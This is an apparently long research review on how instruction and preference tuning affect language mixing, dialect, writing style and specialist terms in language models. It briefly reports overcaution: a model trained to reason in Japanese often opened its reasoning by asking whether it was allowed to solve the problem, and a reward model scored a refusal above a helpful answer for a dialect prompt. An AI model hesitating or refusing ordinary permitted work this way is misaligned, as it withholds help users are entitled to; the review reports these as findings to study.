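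### Confusion and code-switching

Language confusion occurs when a model uses a language that the user didn't ask for or expect. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The основная concept of machine learning involves…", in which a Russian word for "main" appears in an English answer. Developers train against this because it makes answers hard to read and the model look incompetent.

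The Chinese engineer's sentence about a transformer and its logits also contains foreign words, but its readers know and expect them, which a program can't detect just by checking the alphabet. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, give other legitimate cases, such as "Python" in non-English text or an English explanation of a Chinese phrase. They conclude that simply restricting a model to one language doesn't work.

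Zhang and colleagues also measured confusion in leading 2025 models with a translation test designed to trigger it. Stray Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's responses, 0.67% of GPT-5-Chat's and 5.07% of those from a large Qwen3 model. Such errors were uncommon, but a model with millions of users would still produce many of them.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

The problem was much worse in some earlier models. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, built a benchmark covering 15 languages. In 2,600 prompts, the user writes in one language and expects a reply in it. In another 4,500, an English instruction asks for a reply in a different language. The benchmark has two main scores:

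$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|} \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of responses with no line in the wrong language. The word-level pass rate (WPR) is the share of those passing responses that also have no single word in the wrong language. If 20 of 100 Arabic responses contain a line of English, and 4 of the other 80 contain a stray English word, the LPR is 80% and the WPR is 95%.

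For languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, the word-level check looks for English dictionary words. It skips capitalised words because Japanese writers, for example, commonly use acronyms such as "AI". But the engineer's sentence would probably fail because "transformer" is in the dictionary. A perfect WPR can therefore mean that a model avoids some English that its readers would accept.

Instruction tuning had opposite effects on Llama 2 and Command R. In six languages, including Arabic, Korean and Chinese, the base version of Llama 2 70B had an LPR of 98.5%, but the instruction-tuned version scored only 6.0% because it usually replied in English. Tuning raised the LPR of Cohere's Command R from 85.9% to 99.6%. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct no longer had Llama 2's problem, scoring 99.0% across all 15 languages.

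To find the cause, Marchisio and colleagues tuned the Command R base model themselves, using either English data alone or English data mixed with other languages. These are the results for prompts that expect a reply in the same language:

| Version of Command R | LPR | WPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 86.2 | 98.7 |
| Base model with five worked examples | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| English instruction tuning | 77.8 | 96.2 |
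| English instruction and preference tuning | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Multilingual instruction and preference tuning | 98.9 | 93.4 |

Multilingual instruction tuning nearly eliminated lines in the wrong language, even though only 10% of its data was in languages other than English. So the harm came from the English-only data, not from instruction tuning itself.

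Preference tuning lowered the WPR in both cases, so more responses contained isolated English words. This suggests that preference tuning doesn't always suppress mixing. Some of those words may have been terms that a bilingual would use, but the benchmark can't separate them from mistakes. It also has no prompts that mix languages, a gap that Oh and colleagues later addressed with OLA.

### Penalising the wrong language

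Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to make the next word of a good answer more likely. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, argue that this can worsen language confusion because it doesn't explicitly penalise words in the wrong language. They tried ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning for giving a rejected answer a high probability. They used about 10,000 Korean prompts, each with a preferred answer in Korean and a rejected one in English.

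After ORPO training, 99.7% of responses from an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model had more than 90% of their sentences in Korean, up from 71.2%. With a setting that made the model's word choices much more random, the training raised the share from 0.5% to 96.8%. Scores on a test of Korean knowledge didn't fall significantly.

However, ordinary fine-tuning on the same Korean answers worked about as well, which weakens the argument that a penalty is necessary. Probabilities add up to one, so making the Korean word more likely already makes the alternatives less likely in total. ORPO did produce a larger gap in probability between Korean and mixed text. Lee and colleagues tested this with Korean answers in which they had replaced eight random words with English or Chinese translations, and the ORPO models gave these much lower probabilities than the originals.

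Lee and colleagues kept only preferred answers written entirely in Korean. After ORPO, the average share of Korean words in the smaller model's responses rounded to 100%, up from 97% at the same level of randomness. Lee and colleagues note that many responses with a few English words were perfectly acceptable, so the training may well have removed some good mixing along with the bad, though they didn't test for this.

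Deng and colleagues use a more targeted penalty. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features are active almost only on text in one language. To find the Chinese ones, Deng and colleagues took each feature's average activation on Chinese text, subtracted its average on text in other languages, and picked the features with the largest difference.

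The value of a model's Chinese feature began to rise before the model switched into Chinese by mistake. Subtracting the feature at that point made the switch less likely, while subtracting an English feature had little effect. This suggests that the high value helps cause the mistake.

Their method, SASFT, adds a penalty for such high values to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{s}\max\bigl(0,\; f_s(x) - \alpha_j\bigr)\Bigr]$$

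$L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual training error, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers the features of the unwanted language. $f_s(x)$ is the value of feature $s$ at a token, and $\alpha_j$ is its average in text of language $j$. Suppose a Chinese feature averages −1 in Thai text. If it reaches 2 at a token in a Thai training example, the penalty there is 3, but if it is −2, there is no penalty. Text meant to be in Chinese is exempt.

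Deng and colleagues applied SASFT to five base models, with three unwanted languages (Chinese, Russian and Korean) and two sizes of training set. In 23 of the 30 cases, it reduced unexpected switching by more than half compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma 2 2B's switching into Korean, which had the highest starting rate, fell from 3.45% of responses to 0.73%. Nearly all the other starting rates were below 1%.

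There is little sign that SASFT lowers performance in general. On seven multilingual tests of skills such as coding, translation and maths, the SASFT models scored higher than the ordinarily tuned ones in 19 of 35 comparisons and lower in 15, with a largest drop of 2.9 points.

But these results can't show whether wanted switching survived. Deng and colleagues measured switching only on questions whose ideal answers contain none of the unwanted language, and they detected it by script. An English answer about a Chinese idiom needs Chinese characters, so it presumably also needs a high value for the Chinese feature, which the training discourages. SASFT shouldn't directly discourage English terms in Chinese prose, because English was not one of the languages penalised.

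The Language Confusion Gate is meant to prevent mistaken language switches while allowing legitimate ones. It is a small network that runs beside the model and predicts which families of scripts would be appropriate for the next token. If Chinese characters would be out of place, for example, it blocks them for that token only. This usually leaves the model a good alternative. When Qwen3 8B was at risk of switching by mistake, at least one of its three most likely tokens was in the right language 99.3% of the time. In translations by a larger Qwen3 model, the gate reduced the share of responses with stray Latin letters from 4.4% to 0.4%.

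Zhang and colleagues train the gate on the model's own likely next tokens, after correcting for a bias towards languages with a lot of training data. This should preserve mixing that the model is already likely to produce. But if earlier tuning had made English terms very unlikely in Chinese text, nothing in the gate's training would lead it to restore them.

### Reasoning in one language

Reasoning models brought much more mixing, at least in their working. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes an early version, R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and a required format. It sometimes combined English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning. For the finished model, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

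$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

Even a small difference in this reward can have a large effect on training. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the training method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 answers are correct, but eight have reasoning entirely in Chinese and eight use English for 5% of the words. Their rewards differ by only 0.05, but after the division, the first eight get +1 and the others −1, the same values as if eight answers had been right and eight wrong. The training would then discourage an English technical term as strongly as it would discourage an error in a group where half the answers were wrong.

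DeepSeek tested the reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, maths performance was comparable and coding performance was slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. A slight drop on one benchmark in one small model is weak evidence that the reward generally harms performance.

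Li and colleagues found a larger effect in QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages on 77.4% of Chinese maths problems. When they blocked English words so that the model had to reason in Chinese, its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017), a net loss of 28 of the 500 problems.

Some of the model's switches resemble those of human specialists. For example, it wrote that division "会 undefined" ("becomes undefined") when x is 0. The two obvious Chinese alternatives are 无意义, which can also mean "meaningless", and 未定义, which can suggest that nobody has defined the thing yet.

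Blocking words is crude, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and may itself lower accuracy by forcing the model into awkward wording. But on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the same restriction raised accuracy. They suggest the model had learned this material better in Chinese and switched to English by default. They also trained a small network to predict which switches would help, and used it to allow, block or force them. This improved accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the exam questions, though the gains varied a lot between random splits of the data.

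Other reasoning models lost little accuracy when restricted to Chinese. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, gave logic puzzles to three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On Chinese puzzles, the models were about as accurate when they could reason only in Chinese characters as when they had no restriction. They already reasoned mostly in Chinese when the question was in Chinese, so the restriction removed less mixing.

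Performance fell much more for Hindi, Arabic and Japanese, where making the models reason in the user's own script gave the worst results. For Hindi puzzles, allowing only Latin letters raised accuracy by 44 to 115% in relative terms. This probably reflects the models' weakness in Hindi more than any benefit of mixing, since combining scripts did no better than using Latin or Chinese script alone.

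Later work found similar losses. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports that prompting models, or fine-tuning them on 100 to 250 examples, made them reason in the requested language more often but markedly reduced their accuracy. A model might do badly in Swahili because it misunderstands a question written in Swahili, so *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) kept the maths questions in English and changed only the language of the reasoning. It found that accuracy could still fall substantially.

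More training may reduce the loss in performance. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason in Japanese, starting from a version of Qwen3 that had received extra training on Japanese text. The model reasoned in Japanese on every test, even when the questions were in English. On most of the English tests, it remained competitive with models that reasoned in English, but it did worse on Japanese versions of the science and maths tests.

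Reasoning in Japanese didn't improve scores on Japanese culture either. On a test of everyday moral judgements in Japan, the new model scored 86.7%, compared with 88.3% for the model it started from. On a second cultural test, the scores were 85.8% and 97.9%. Jinnai suspects that training mostly on maths, coding and logic made the model lose some of its social knowledge. A control model given the same training with English reasoning could show how much of the drop comes from the language.

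The training also had an odd, unintended side effect. On four English-language tests, about 85% of the model's chains of reasoning began with a question about whether it was allowed to solve the problem. Scoring only the final answers would not have revealed this.

### What reaches the reader

The measured accuracy losses come from keeping a model's reasoning in one language. Users get more wrong answers as a result, which is a different problem from losing natural mixed-language writing. Wang and colleagues found that answers mostly stayed in the user's language even when the reasoning was mixed, and DeepSeek's consistency reward is calculated only from the words in the reasoning. A model could therefore learn to reason entirely in Chinese and still use English terms normally in its answers.

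*Think Natively* (2025) trains the model with a penalty of a full point if a language detector finds a second language in either its reasoning or its answer. To protect accuracy, it also rewards reasoning that matches the model's English reasoning. But a penalty this strict could discourage the English terms that an engineer expects.

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that ordinary tuning reduces language mixing. On Chinese maths problems, the base version of Qwen2.5 32B switched languages in 14.8% of its responses and the instruction-tuned version in 8.8%. The share of tokens outside the prompt's language fell from 1.42% to 0.23%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to training on answers that are mostly in one language, followed by preference tuning that rewards such answers.

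That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one pair of models, because the output of DeepSeek's base model was too rambling for a fair comparison. The outputs were also long maths solutions, not prose for a bilingual reader. Nobody judged whether readers would have welcomed the missing language switches, so the result is evidence of normalisation but not yet of an alignment tax.

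## Does tuning push models towards one standard style and dialect?

Tuning often makes a model's English less like human writing, and makes the model less likely to switch to dialect or casual language when a user does. But tuned models don't all end up with the same style, and even the base models copied very little dialect grammar.

### Turning style into numbers

In 1988, the linguist Douglas Biber published a widely used method in which a program counts 67 features of words and grammar in a large collection of texts. A statistical technique called factor analysis then finds groups of features that tend to rise and fall together. Biber found six groups in English and called each one a dimension.

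One dimension runs from "involved" to "informational" writing. Involved writing has many short words, second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs and verbs of private thought, such as "assume" and "believe". "I think you'll love it here" is involved, while "Residents report considerable satisfaction with local amenities" is informational.

To score a text, the program calculates how many standard deviations each feature is above or below its average. It adds the values for features of involved writing and subtracts those for features of informational writing. If there were only three features, and a text was 2 standard deviations above average for verbs of thought, 1 above for second-person pronouns and 1 below for word length, it would score 2 + 1 − (−1) = 4.

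The right score depends on the kind of text. A contract should be informational and a letter to a friend should be involved, so a model with one fixed style will write at least one of them in the wrong style.

### Base and tuned models against human writers

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used Biber's dimensions to compare 16 models with human writers. They gave each model the first 500 words of texts from a collection of contemporary British English and compared its continuations with the human ones.

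Human writers also change style partway through a text. In this collection, the second parts were on average 1.5 points less involved than the first. The benchmark therefore divides a model's average shift on each dimension by the standard error of the human shift:

$$b_d = \frac{\overline{\Delta v_d}}{\text{SE}(i_d)}$$

Here $\Delta v_d$ is the difference between the human and model continuations on dimension $d$, and $i_d$ is the difference between the two parts of the human text. A standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so a high score means that the shift is reliable, but a reader might still find it small.

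The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human writers. Its overall shift was about as large as the shift between the two parts of a human text. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 also did well, especially at using words that depend on the situation, such as "here" and "yesterday". Most other models were too explicit. Most also wrote in a more informational style than the humans, though they generally matched how narrative a text was.

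The shift varied by genre. Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version that completes text. Press and academic writing were much the same from both, but humour, mystery, romance and general fiction differed. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the completion version had also been through RLHF. Llama's base and tuned versions make a better comparison, but the tuned one failed completely on some texts, which all got nearly the same scores. Its average therefore mixes a change of style with these failures, much as a few zeros lowered the tuned Qwen model's average in ChiEngMixBench.

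Models drifted much further from human style in Czech. Claude 3 Opus came closest to it, but its overall score was nearly 40, and even the worst models in English scored only slightly higher. The Czech and English scores aren't strictly comparable, because the Czech score combines eight dimensions and the English score six. No base model worked properly in Czech either, as most repeated themselves or lapsed into English (language confusion). The Czech results therefore can't show whether the drift came from tuning or from a shortage of Czech training data.

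*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison of base and tuned models. It uses a similar design with Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base and an Instruct version, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. Its main collection has 8,290 texts, including academic articles, news, blogs, novels and film scripts.

The tuned models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. GPT-4o, for example, wrote "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, nouns such as "destruction" and "consumption" that are made from other words. Both sizes of the base Llama model were closer to the human rates for both features. So tuning seems to have given Llama a dense, noun-heavy style that the base model didn't have, and the style was no weaker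 in the larger model.

Both studies gave the tuned models an extra instruction to continue in the same style, while the base models received only the text. That should have helped the tuned models, so it's unlikely to explain why they did worse. But prompts do affect style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT used, its style became closer to GPT-4o's than to its own style with a short prompt. Some of the "tuned style" may be a default that a better prompt could change. Neither study shows which stage of tuning caused the shift.

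### One style or several?

Tuned models share some habits but remain easy to tell apart. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews written by six models formed six separate clusters on a map of writing style. Reinhart and colleagues trained a program to identify whether a text was written by a human or by one of the six models they studied. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same model.

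Some of these differences exist before tuning. GPT-4o uses words such as "barely" and "nearly" more than people do, while Llama uses them less, even in its base versions.

Tuning can reduce the use of em dashes, a habit people associate with AI. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for ten essays before tuning and ten after. The base model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the tuned model used none. Features of markdown, the plain-text code for headings, bullet points and bold type, fell from 28 to 5. The test is tiny, and the base model's rate comes from only four dashes. The base model may also have been imitating web pages instead of writing essays, which would explain some of its markdown.

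Whether tuning strengthens or weakens a stylistic habit probably depends on the tuning method. Both tuned Llama models in Freeburg's larger test used no em dashes, while GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words and the later GPT-5.4 used 1.43. Human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Freeburg concludes that OpenAI's tuning amplified a tendency that Meta's removed. That is plausible, but without a base version of GPT-4.1 to test, it is a guess.

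The models' vocabulary habits are also partly shared and partly separate. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used "camaraderie", "palpable", "tapestry" and "intricate" at more than 100 times the human rate. Reinhart and colleagues found that word use in Llama's Instruct models also differed more from human word use than it did in the base models.

Human feedback may cause some of this overuse. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, imitated the rating stage of preference tuning and found that participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain words. Training on thousands of such choices could lead a model to use a word like "intricate" in every answer, even if each rater only liked it in one. Reward models can add further bias, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that they may reward the familiar phrasing of particular model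 families regardless of quality.

### Copying the other speaker's grammar

People tend to reuse the grammar they have just heard. After "I gave you the book", a speaker is more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother". A model with one fixed style should do this less.

In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) tested eight pairs of base and tuned Llama and Gemma models. Each model replaced one speaker in 707 short English dialogues. Software broke every turn into grammatical rules, such as "a noun phrase can be a determiner and a noun", and counted how many rules from the previous turn reappeared in the reply.

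The result looks like the opposite of a fixed style. The tuned models reused 19 to 26% of the rules, and the base models reused 14 to 17%. All eight tuned models reused more than the human speakers had at the same points. Half of the base models were statistically indistinguishable from the humans, and the rest reused slightly more.

But the tuned models' replies contained more grammatical structure, so they had more chances to match by accident. They also overlapped more with turns from unrelated conversations. When Eberstadt held the amount of structure in the reply constant, the odds that a tuned model reused a given rule were about 40% lower than for its base model. With this control, all eight base models reused rules more than the humans did, but three of the tuned models no longer clearly did.

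Tuned models therefore seem to adapt less to the other speaker's grammar, although their replies overlap with it more. This is only weak evidence of a more fixed style, because the dialogues came from websites for English learners and the models could write at most 40 tokens per turn. A reply can also share grammar with the previous turn just because both are about the same topic.

### Replies to dialect

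Dialect provides a clearer test of whether a model adapts. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, sent GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. They counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and again in the replies. These are the results for six of the varieties:

| Variety | Features in messages | Features in replies | Replies as % of messages |
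| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American | 295 | 230 | 78 |
| Standard British | 291 | 210 | 72 |
| Indian | 73 | 12 | 16 |
| Kenyan | 90 | 9 | 10 |
| African American | 63 | 2 | 3 |
| Jamaican | 51 | 1 | 2 |

Nineteen of the Kenyan messages left out an article, as in "All I wish you is happy stay", but only one reply did.

The gap between 78% and 2% exaggerates how differently the model responded to different people. Many of the "American" features are ordinary grammar, such as the "-s" in "that helps", and would appear in any reply in standard English. GPT-3.5 wrote standard English to nearly everyone, usually with American spelling. Even when replying to British writers, it used British spelling about 40 percentage points less often than they did. Fleisig and colleagues didn't compare it with a base model, so their results don't show that tuning was responsible.

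Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, looked for the cause by testing 10 lines of open models after each stage of training. They wrote requests in standard American English and then in other varieties. One request in African American English mentions "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies". They ignored anything that a reply had copied from the request and calculated a convergence ratio:

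$$\text{CR} = \frac{D(r_{\text{dialect}}) - D(r_{\text{standard}})}{D(p_{\text{dialect}}) - D(p_{\text{standard}})}$$

$D$ is the share of possible places in which a dialect feature occurs. The two requests are $p_{\text{dialect}}$ and $p_{\text{standard}}$, and their replies are $r_{\text{dialect}}$ and $r_{\text{standard}}$. If the dialect request uses the features in 50% of possible places, its reply uses them in 5%, and the standard request and its reply use none, the ratio is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. For spelling and some varieties, the researchers used rates per 100 words instead.

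In OLMo 2 7B, the ratio for British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after instruction tuning and 0.058 after preference tuning. A final round of reinforcement learning hardly changed it. Preference tuning also made all 10 model lines less likely to switch to informal English when the user did. But OLMo 2 7B still became more formal when the user did, so it would match a user's formality more readily than their informality.

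The base model had much less dialect grammar to lose. Its ratio for African American English was only 0.022, and it was near zero after instruction tuning, so later training can't have removed much more.

When Kou and colleagues asked the tuned model OLMo 2 7B to reply in African American English, it used the dialect's features at 57% of the rate in authentic writing, compared with about 1% by default. The model could still produce the dialect, so its near absence by default is at least partly suppression. The model may also have lost some of its ability, and ruling that out would require knowing how well the base model does when given good examples.

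Some finished models don't always answer in standard English. Five deployed chatbots almost never replied in African American English, but their ratios for Nigerian Pidgin ranged from 0.116 to 0.502, higher than those of any tuned open model in the study.

### From a reward to a reply

Reward models are one suspected cause of this default. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on African American English, which they call African American Language. When they used software to convert 1,843 prompts and their answers into the dialect, the models became, on average, 4 percentage points less accurate at picking the better answer. For example, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a number when a question was in standard English, but did the reverse when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

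All 17 also gave higher scores to the standard versions of the answers, even when the prompt was in dialect. The average gap in scores ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations.

The results were quite different for 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written. Six reward models preferred standard English, nine preferred African American English and two had no clear preference. These texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which are an unusual input for a reward model. But the converted texts have problems too. Speakers of the dialect rated one conversion tool's output only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have been penalising awkward writing as well as dialect.

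A bias like this could affect a model's replies through reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes two equally helpful answers to a question, and the reward model scores the standard English answer 1.6 and the dialect answer 1.2. Training then makes the standard answer more likely. If this happens often enough, the model may stop using the dialect even though nobody intended this. DPO can also teach the model this preference if it is present in the pairs of answers used for training.

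Reinforcement learning acts only on answers the model writes, which limits how much a biased reward model can suppress dialect. OLMo 2 7B had almost stopped writing African American English before preference tuning began, so a biased reward model would rarely have had a dialect answer to penalize.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026; a different Yang from the one behind ChiEngMixBench) tested ten reward models by changing only the dialect of the question and keeping the answer the same. On average, the models gave higher scores to standard English in algorithm problems, but to African American English in logic and planning problems. All of these effects were small. They also needn't affect the dialect of a model's replies, since reinforcement learning mostly compares answers to the same question, and a penalty shared by all those answers favours none of them.

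Kou and colleagues came closer to testing whether tuned models pick up the preference. They took pairs of replies that differed only in features of the user's variety of English, such as "who keep dragging you" and "who keeps dragging you", and measured how DPO had changed the probability of each. After they adjusted for how likely the replies already were, DPO favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching a user's African American English or Singlish in all 10 lines of models.

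The average difference was small, about 2% in the probability of each token. The researchers chose this analysis after registering their plan. Their registered analysis found a difference in the same direction in nine lines, but the result was clear in only two. Social prestige may not explain the difference, because spelling "colour" with a "u" is very different from changing a verb form.

Preference data can change a model's replies, but not easily or precisely. The researchers tested this by training a small OLMo model to prefer dialect. Adding 20,000 pairs in which the dialect answer was preferred, or 14% of the data, had no detectable effect on features that the pairs didn't contain. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, the convergence ratio for those features rose by 0.043 on average, but the model also began inserting dialect into replies to people who had written in standard English.

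*DiaLLM* (2026) found something similar with an explicit reward for dialect features. Reinforcement learning produced text with more of those features than the other training methods did, but a separate program that identifies varieties of English did not rate that text as the most recognisably Indian or Australian.

It is still unclear whether training with the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested would standardise a model's replies. The obvious experiment is to take a model that still uses dialect and train two copies of it, with reward models that differ only in how they score dialect.

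### Less variety or worse writing?

If 1,000 applicants polish their cover letters with the same model, every letter might improve while the letters become more alike. Variety is a property of the whole set, so it can fall without the quality of individual letters falling, and vice versa.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that when models polished or rephrased people's writing, the styles became more alike but the meaning stayed the same. A reader might not notice this from any one text. The paper also found that the variety of linguistic complexity online dropped sharply around the launch of ChatGPT, though this is only a correlation. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the same pattern across more than 880,000 texts, in what appears to be the published version of this research.

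Language models sometimes change a writer's style enough that the writer would notice. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that even when models made minimal edits to essays, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and used 40 to 87% more adjectives. Human editors typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. A less personal essay is a worse result for someone who asked for light corrections, even if it is polished. These studies compare tuned models with people, not with base models, so they can't show how much of the change comes from tuning.

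There is a good case for replying in standard English by default. Someone who writes to a chatbot in dialect may want text for an employer or a teacher, and may not want a machine to imitate how they talk. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Kou and colleagues cite research in which Black Americans wanted a choice. A reply in standard English is therefore an alignment tax only if the user wanted something else.

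Users who want dialect may still get a poor version of it. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to imitate the user's style, native speakers rated its replies as more stereotyped and as showing less comprehension. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but were 18% worse for stereotyping. Counting dialect features can't detect this problem, because a caricature may contain more of them than a natural reply. Testing whether tuning made the imitations worse would require native speakers to judge replies from a base model and its tuned version without knowing which was which.

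## Do tuned models lose specialist terms and formats?

Tuned models often get worse at specialist formats, but a different prompt can bring back much of the ability. The evidence that they forget specialist terms is weaker, and the most direct test covers only small models.

Suppose a cardiologist asks for a case report and the model writes "heart attack" throughout. Tuning may have made the model unable to produce the term "myocardial infarction". The model may still be able to produce it but default to words that any patient would understand. Or tuning may have made it turn every answer into a friendly explanation, so that it can't keep to the format of a case report. A tester can distinguish these possibilities by measuring the probability the model assigns to the term in a medical sentence, asking it to write for cardiologists, and giving it a half-finished case report to continue.

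### Do tuned models still know the terms?

In the test from *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, a model reads a sentence from a research paper that stops just before a specialist term. One sentence ends "involved the use of an Experience", and the missing word is "replay". (In experience replay, an AI system learns again from stored records of what it did before.) The score is the term's rank among all the tokens the model could produce next, so the best score is 1. The test uses rank because tuning can distort a model's confidence, which affects probabilities but not ranks.

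The comparison covered base and chat versions of six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using papers on AI, physics, biology and economics. The base versions generally ranked the right terms higher. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B got worse in all four fields after tuning, while Qwen2 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B had smaller losses and occasional gains.

A worse rank doesn't mean that a model has lost a term. If the base model ranks "replay" first and the chat model ranks "buffer" and "memory" above it, the chat model scores worse, even though it still gives "replay" a higher probability than tens of thousands of other tokens. The chat models also had to continue bare sentences, which their tuning didn't prepare them for. The test's results had a correlation of 0.99 with results from questions taken by hand from a textbook, but that check used only base models, so it can't show that the comparison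 with chat models is fair.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, also found a loss after tuning. They altered the results in abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and tested whether models and human experts could identify the originals. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the one to which it assigned a higher probability per token. Models chose the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for human experts, but chat and instruction-tuned versions did worse than their base models (p = 0.002). The altered abstracts mostly kept the same vocabulary, so the test measures how well a model recognises plausible results, not its knowledge of terms. The loss also conflicts with the much larger comparison by Bondielli and colleagues, in which instruction tuning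 barely changed how 95 models ranked true and false statements.

Perplexity on specialist text is a poor measure of specialist knowledge. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a model with 0.1 billion parameters whose perplexity on medical text halved during training. It still scored only 27.9% on a four-option multiple-choice medical exam, where guessing would score 25%. The model had learned the style of medical writing but few of the facts. A tuned model might have higher perplexity on medical text than its base model and still retain as much medical knowledge.

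Tests of factual recall don't show the same loss. Tuning didn't lower scores on Plečko and colleagues' test of population statistics, and a better prompt helped DeepSeek's tuned models recall medical codes. Both results make it less likely that tuning erases much specialist knowledge, though neither involved choosing the right word in running text.

### Training on translations

Translators of legal and medical texts need exact terms and control over register. Several studies have tested how training a model on a large number of translated sentences affects these abilities. Because this training prepares a model for translation rather than for being a helpful assistant, the studies show how tuning can weaken related skills, but not how much ordinary post-training weakens them.

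Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024), in *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, trained LLaMA and Falcon base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters to translate between English and German, Russian or Chinese. They used up to 89,000 sentence pairs translated by people, and up to 1.4 million pairs from the web for some of the models. General translation quality usually improved, but three other abilities got worse after only 18,000 pairs:

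- **Formality.** German has formal and informal words for "you". Given five examples in the informal style, LLaMA 7B used the informal forms 98.2% of the time before training and 86.2% after it.
- **Technical text.** Again with five examples, LLaMA 7B's score for translating texts about COVID-19 from English into Russian fell from 0.8308 to 0.8234. Scores on most of the other technical texts, including legal and medical ones, also fell.
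- **Longer passages.** The Russian word for "book" is feminine, so a model that ignores the previous sentence may call a book "she" in English. Falcon 40B's accuracy on words of this kind fell from 91% to 85%.

The technical loss is tiny and may have little to do with terms. The scores come from COMET, a program that estimates a translation's overall quality, so a lower score could reflect a wrong medical term or just clumsy word order. The models may also have become worse at learning from the five examples. Stap and colleagues cite earlier work in which including such examples in training partly prevented the loss. Not every difficult kind of language was translated worse, since LLaMA 65B's translations of idioms stayed as good or improved.

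Stap and colleagues largely prevented the losses in LLaMA 7B, the only model they tested this way, by mixing ordinary text in a single language into the training data. Training on translations alone lowered accuracy by up to 19.8 percentage points for formal German and 11 for informal German. When half of the data was news commentary in one language, the losses were 2.5 and 0.7 points. With this mix, scores on legal and medical text stayed about the same as the base model's, and general translation quality was slightly better than after training on the same number of examples, all of them translations.

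Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) later found a much larger loss in a model that had already learned to follow instructions. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish-English pairs. Its translation score rose from 86.0 to 87.0, but its average score for following instructions about formality, grammatical gender and length fell from 71.1 to 32.3. When asked for a formal tone, it translated "what is your favorite movie?" with the formal *su* before this training and the informal *tu* afterwards. Its accuracy on formality fell by more than 30 points to 56.1%. A model that ignored the instruction would get about 50%.

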